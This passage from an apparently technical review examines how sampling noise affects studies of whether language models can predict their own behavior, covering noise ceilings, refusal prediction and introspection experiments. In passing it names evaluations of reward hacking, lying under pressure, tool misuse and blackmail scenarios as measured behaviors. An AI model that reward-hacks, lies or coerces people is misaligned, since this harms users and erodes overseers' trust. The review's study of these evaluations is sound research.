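| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The weak result in the first row comes partly from the tool-misuse evaluation, where every model predicted that it would misbehave 0 percent of the time under every condition. A constant prediction can't rank the conditions, so the study gave it a correlation of zero, and more samples of the behavior wouldn't change that score.

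When models saw the exact questions, asking them about themselves gave no advantage over asking them about AI agents in general (difference in correlation −0.03, 95 percent interval −0.10 to 0.03). In another test, each model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with the other models' behavior.

### Whether the noise ceilings are too high

Blandfort and Pawar estimated a separate ceiling for each of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. They simulated 300 pairs of repeat measurements from the measured rates, correlated the two members of each pair, and took the square root of the average correlation as the ceiling. They excluded 15 combinations, nine in which the model never showed the behavior under any test condition and six in which the simulated reliability was below 0.5.

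Simulating from uncorrected measured rates probably overstates the reliability. With 20 samples per condition, a simulated reliability of 0.80 would correspond to a true reliability of about 0.74, and a model's share of the ceiling would rise only from 0.27 to 0.28. A simulated reliability of 0.60 would correspond to a true reliability of about 0.30, and the share would rise from 0.27 to 0.38. Some combinations also pass the cutoff of 0.5 even though their conditions don't really differ.

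Another feature of the simulation makes the ceilings too low. Suppose a model always gives in on 10 of 20 questions and never on the other 10. Its measured rate would be 50 percent every time researchers repeated those questions. The simulation instead treats the 20 responses as coin flips, which gives the rate a standard error of 11 points and overstates the noise for models that see the exact questions. Researchers could find out which of the two errors is larger by running the same questions again.

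The correlations with other models' behavior give a rough lower bound on the noise ceiling without simulation, because the ceiling must be roughly as high as any correlation with the measured rates, or higher. Other models' behavior correlated with the target model's behavior at 0.89 for reward hacking, 0.83 for knowledge and 0.73 for lying under pressure, so the measurements were clearly good enough to rank the conditions. Yet on reward hacking, models' predictions of their own behavior correlated with their measured behavior at only 0.29, even when they saw the exact questions. Dividing by 0.89 gives about 0.33, so correcting for noise can't raise the figure much further.

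The check gives no reassurance about the airline agent's policy violations, where other models' behavior correlated at −0.09. That evaluation ran eight episodes in each of seven test conditions. With only seven conditions, correlations vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so results for single models mean very little.

Most of these rates also don't measure consistency, because they pool responses to different questions. The airline and blackmail evaluations come closer because they repeat the same task or scenario.

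### Predicting refusals from three responses

Gondil asked four models whether they would refuse 300 requests, each in three wordings, and ran each wording once. The predictions matched 95.7 percent of responses for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 80.0 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. The paper doesn't state the temperature.

With three responses per request, Gondil could measure a refusal rate of only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, none of which is between 40 and 60 percent. The study found almost no requests in that range and concluded that models' behavior is "rarely truly ambiguous". Even if a model refused a request exactly half the time, all three responses would agree 25 percent of the time, and the study would then classify the request as one that the model consistently refuses or answers.

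Accuracy also drops on borderline requests partly because the responses differ between wordings. When the responses to three wordings split two to one, a model that makes the same prediction for all three can be right at most 67 percent of the time. The Claude models reached 75 to 79 percent on these requests, so their predictions must have differed between wordings, usually in the right direction. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the drop from about 95 percent suggests.

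Gondil also reports *d′*, a measure of how well predictions separate refusals from other responses:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it expected to refuse, and z converts a share to a position on the normal curve. For GPT-5.2, d′ fell from 1.78 on "safe" requests to 0.51 on those it refused once in three responses, which the paper calls a 71 percent reduction. But the model never refused a "safe" request in its three responses, so there were no refusals to predict. The paper's correction for extreme rates then sets the hit rate to 0.5, which has a z value of zero, so d′ depends only on false alarms. GPT-5.2's false alarm rate of 3.6 percent gives almost exactly 1.78. The two d′ values therefore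 measure different things, and the 71 percent isn't a meaningful estimate of lost sensitivity.

Variable behavior also explains much of the 7-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 gave split responses on 75 of the 300 requests, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models. A predictor that always named the majority response would score about 92 percent for GPT-5.2 and 96 percent for Claude, so 4 or 5 points of the gap could come from GPT-5.2 being harder to predict. Llama scored low because it predicted far too many refusals. It gave split responses on only 18 requests, so the same predictor would score about 98 percent.

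The definition of refusal matters more than any of this. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8 percent while Llama's barely changes, at 79.7 percent, so Llama moves ahead of GPT-5.2.

### Ground truth without sampling noise

Researchers with access to token probabilities can avoid sampling. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They calculated how much more probable one sentence was than the other under each model, then used eight prompts to ask the model about the sentences' grammar. The models' stated preferences never correlated with the probabilities at more than 0.25. Too few samples can't explain the low correlations, because the probabilities are exact apart from rounding.

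The study also found that a model's answers fit its own probabilities no better than those of similar models, such as copies trained from a different random starting point. Four sets of 1,000 word-prediction items gave the same result. Song and colleagues argue that Binder's experiments didn't control for similarity between models, so Llama might predict its own answers better than GPT-4o predicts them only because the two models are very different. More samples wouldn't answer this objection, because it concerns the comparison between predictors.

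This approach works for fixed sentences but not for behaviors such as refusing, which can take too many forms. The grammar analysis used only the 294 of 1,048 pairs on which at least 5 percent of models disagreed. This probably lowered the correlations by removing the easy cases, but it doesn't explain why models did no better with their own probabilities than with those of other models.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, used a setting they had chosen themselves, the model's temperature, as the ground truth. Responding to Comșa and Shanahan's temperature experiment, they had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. They ran each of nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy"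 sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a follow-up with only low and high temperatures, the models were no more accurate than chance, and they judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures.

### Labels with a wide margin

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had to sample responses, but they designed their labels so that sampling noise would rarely matter. Their pipeline looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

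A model sees its original conversation and predicts whether a given edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is "yes" if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and "no" if it moved by at most 15. The study leaves out edits that fall in between. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, an edit with no effect would almost never be labeled "yes". An edit that moved the true rate from 70 to 30 percent would be labeled "no" only about 2 percent of the time.

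The excluded middle works like an "undecided" class, but excluding it means the scores describe only clear cases. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out unstable behavior, such as a story character whose name changes after minor rewording. They found that training a model on these questions improved its predictions in settings it hadn't seen, but they don't treat success as proof of privileged access.

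### Asking a model about its own variability

No published study appears to ask models directly whether they would respond the same way every time, though several come close. The temperature study asks about a cause of variation, not the variation itself, and Blandfort and Pawar ask for rates that are mostly pooled across different questions.

*SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether 20 models can write a single summary of all the answers they might give to a question, including which are most likely. It concludes that they can write honest summaries when the procedure includes explicit independent sampling. This is useful in practice, but a model that summarizes a set of samples isn't predicting its behavior in advance.

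The ethical dilemmas in *Me, Myself, and π* probably come closest to testing consistency on individual items. The researchers had each model reason through 196 dilemmas ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two possible actions. The model then predicted those probabilities without written reasoning. Ten runs leave considerable error in the average for any one dilemma. If each run ended in a firm choice and the model chose each action half the time, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points.

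Across this and three other tasks, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did on average (p = 0.021). Error in the shared ground truth can't easily create this advantage. But the other models weren't trained on the target model's behavior, so this comparison is weaker than the one Binder and colleagues used.

The paper also reports that GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. It measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a less confident prediction can score better without containing more information about the dilemma. A fairer test would first reduce the confidence of the immediate answers by the amount that brings them closest to the reasoned choices on a separate set of dilemmas.

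### Labels that the prompt already gives away

Even a perfectly measured label may not test self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined studies in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activations. In one study, researchers gave a model prompts that contradicted facts it had learned, such as a prompt giving Rome instead of Paris as the capital of France. They sorted these cases into three classes by how strongly the model's internal state favored each answer, then asked the model to predict the class.

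Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". These classifiers got 48 to 57 percent of the classes right, compared with 42 to 54 percent for the models. A model could therefore have reached its score without using its internal state. In a second experiment, they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

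Consistency labels could have the same weakness. In Larsen's study, instability was concentrated in certain topics, such as copyright, so a model could predict many of the labels from the topic alone. Researchers can check for this by training a simple classifier on the text of the requests and comparing its score with the model's. More samples would make the labels more accurate, but also easier for the classifier to predict.

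Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' experiments may show privileged access. They add that a model could succeed by internally simulating its response, which doesn't require it to represent its own mental processes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the results similarly. It also cites earlier work in which models predicted their own outputs fairly well but did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow.

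### Which conclusions noise could overturn

| Study | Behind each ground-truth value | Temperature | Wordings | Treatment of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, accuracy | 1 run | 0 | 1 | none |
| Binder and colleagues, calibration | 20 runs | 1 | 1 | averages over bins |
| Blandfort and Pawar | from 8 episodes to 60 questions in the examples above | varies by evaluation | 1 per question in most evaluations | simulated ceilings, 15 of 108 combinations dropped |
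| Gondil | 3 runs | not stated | 3, with one run each | none |
| *Me, Myself, and π*, dilemmas | 10 runs | above 0 | 1 | averages the runs |
| Song and colleagues, grammar | exact probabilities | no sampling | 8 for the question | none needed |
| Song and colleagues, temperature | known setting | 0 to 2 | 9 prompts | none needed |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 30 runs before and after an edit | above 0 | original and edited prompt | leaves out changes of 15 to 50 points |

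Noise could overturn Gondil's conclusions that ambiguous behavior is rare and that GPT-5.2 predicts its own behavior much less accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty runs of each wording would be enough to test both conclusions.

An overestimated noise ceiling could also inflate Blandfort and Pawar's estimate of how much there is for a model to know about itself. They estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to one model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with other models' behavior and c is the noise ceiling. If c is too high, the formula counts random error as something the model could have known. Suppose r is 0.50 and the true reliability is 0.35, which would come out as about 0.61 in the simulation. The formula would then put the model-specific share at 59 percent instead of the correct 29 percent. Their estimates are highest for the airline agent's policy violations,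 at about 97 percent, and that evaluation has some of the weakest measurements.

Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of large and small models is uncertain too. The correlation between self-reports and behavior was on average only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. They say they failed to detect a difference and don't claim that the two groups are equal.

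Noise is very unlikely to overturn their finding that asking a model about itself is no better than asking about AI agents in general. The upper end of the interval for the advantage of asking about the model itself is 0.03, and correcting for noise would raise it to only 0.05 even if the true ceilings averaged 0.6. Random label errors are similarly unlikely to overturn the lead that Binder and colleagues found for self-prediction. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues' result concerns short responses after fine-tuning, while the other concerns rates of behavior over many situations, mostly without fine-tuning.
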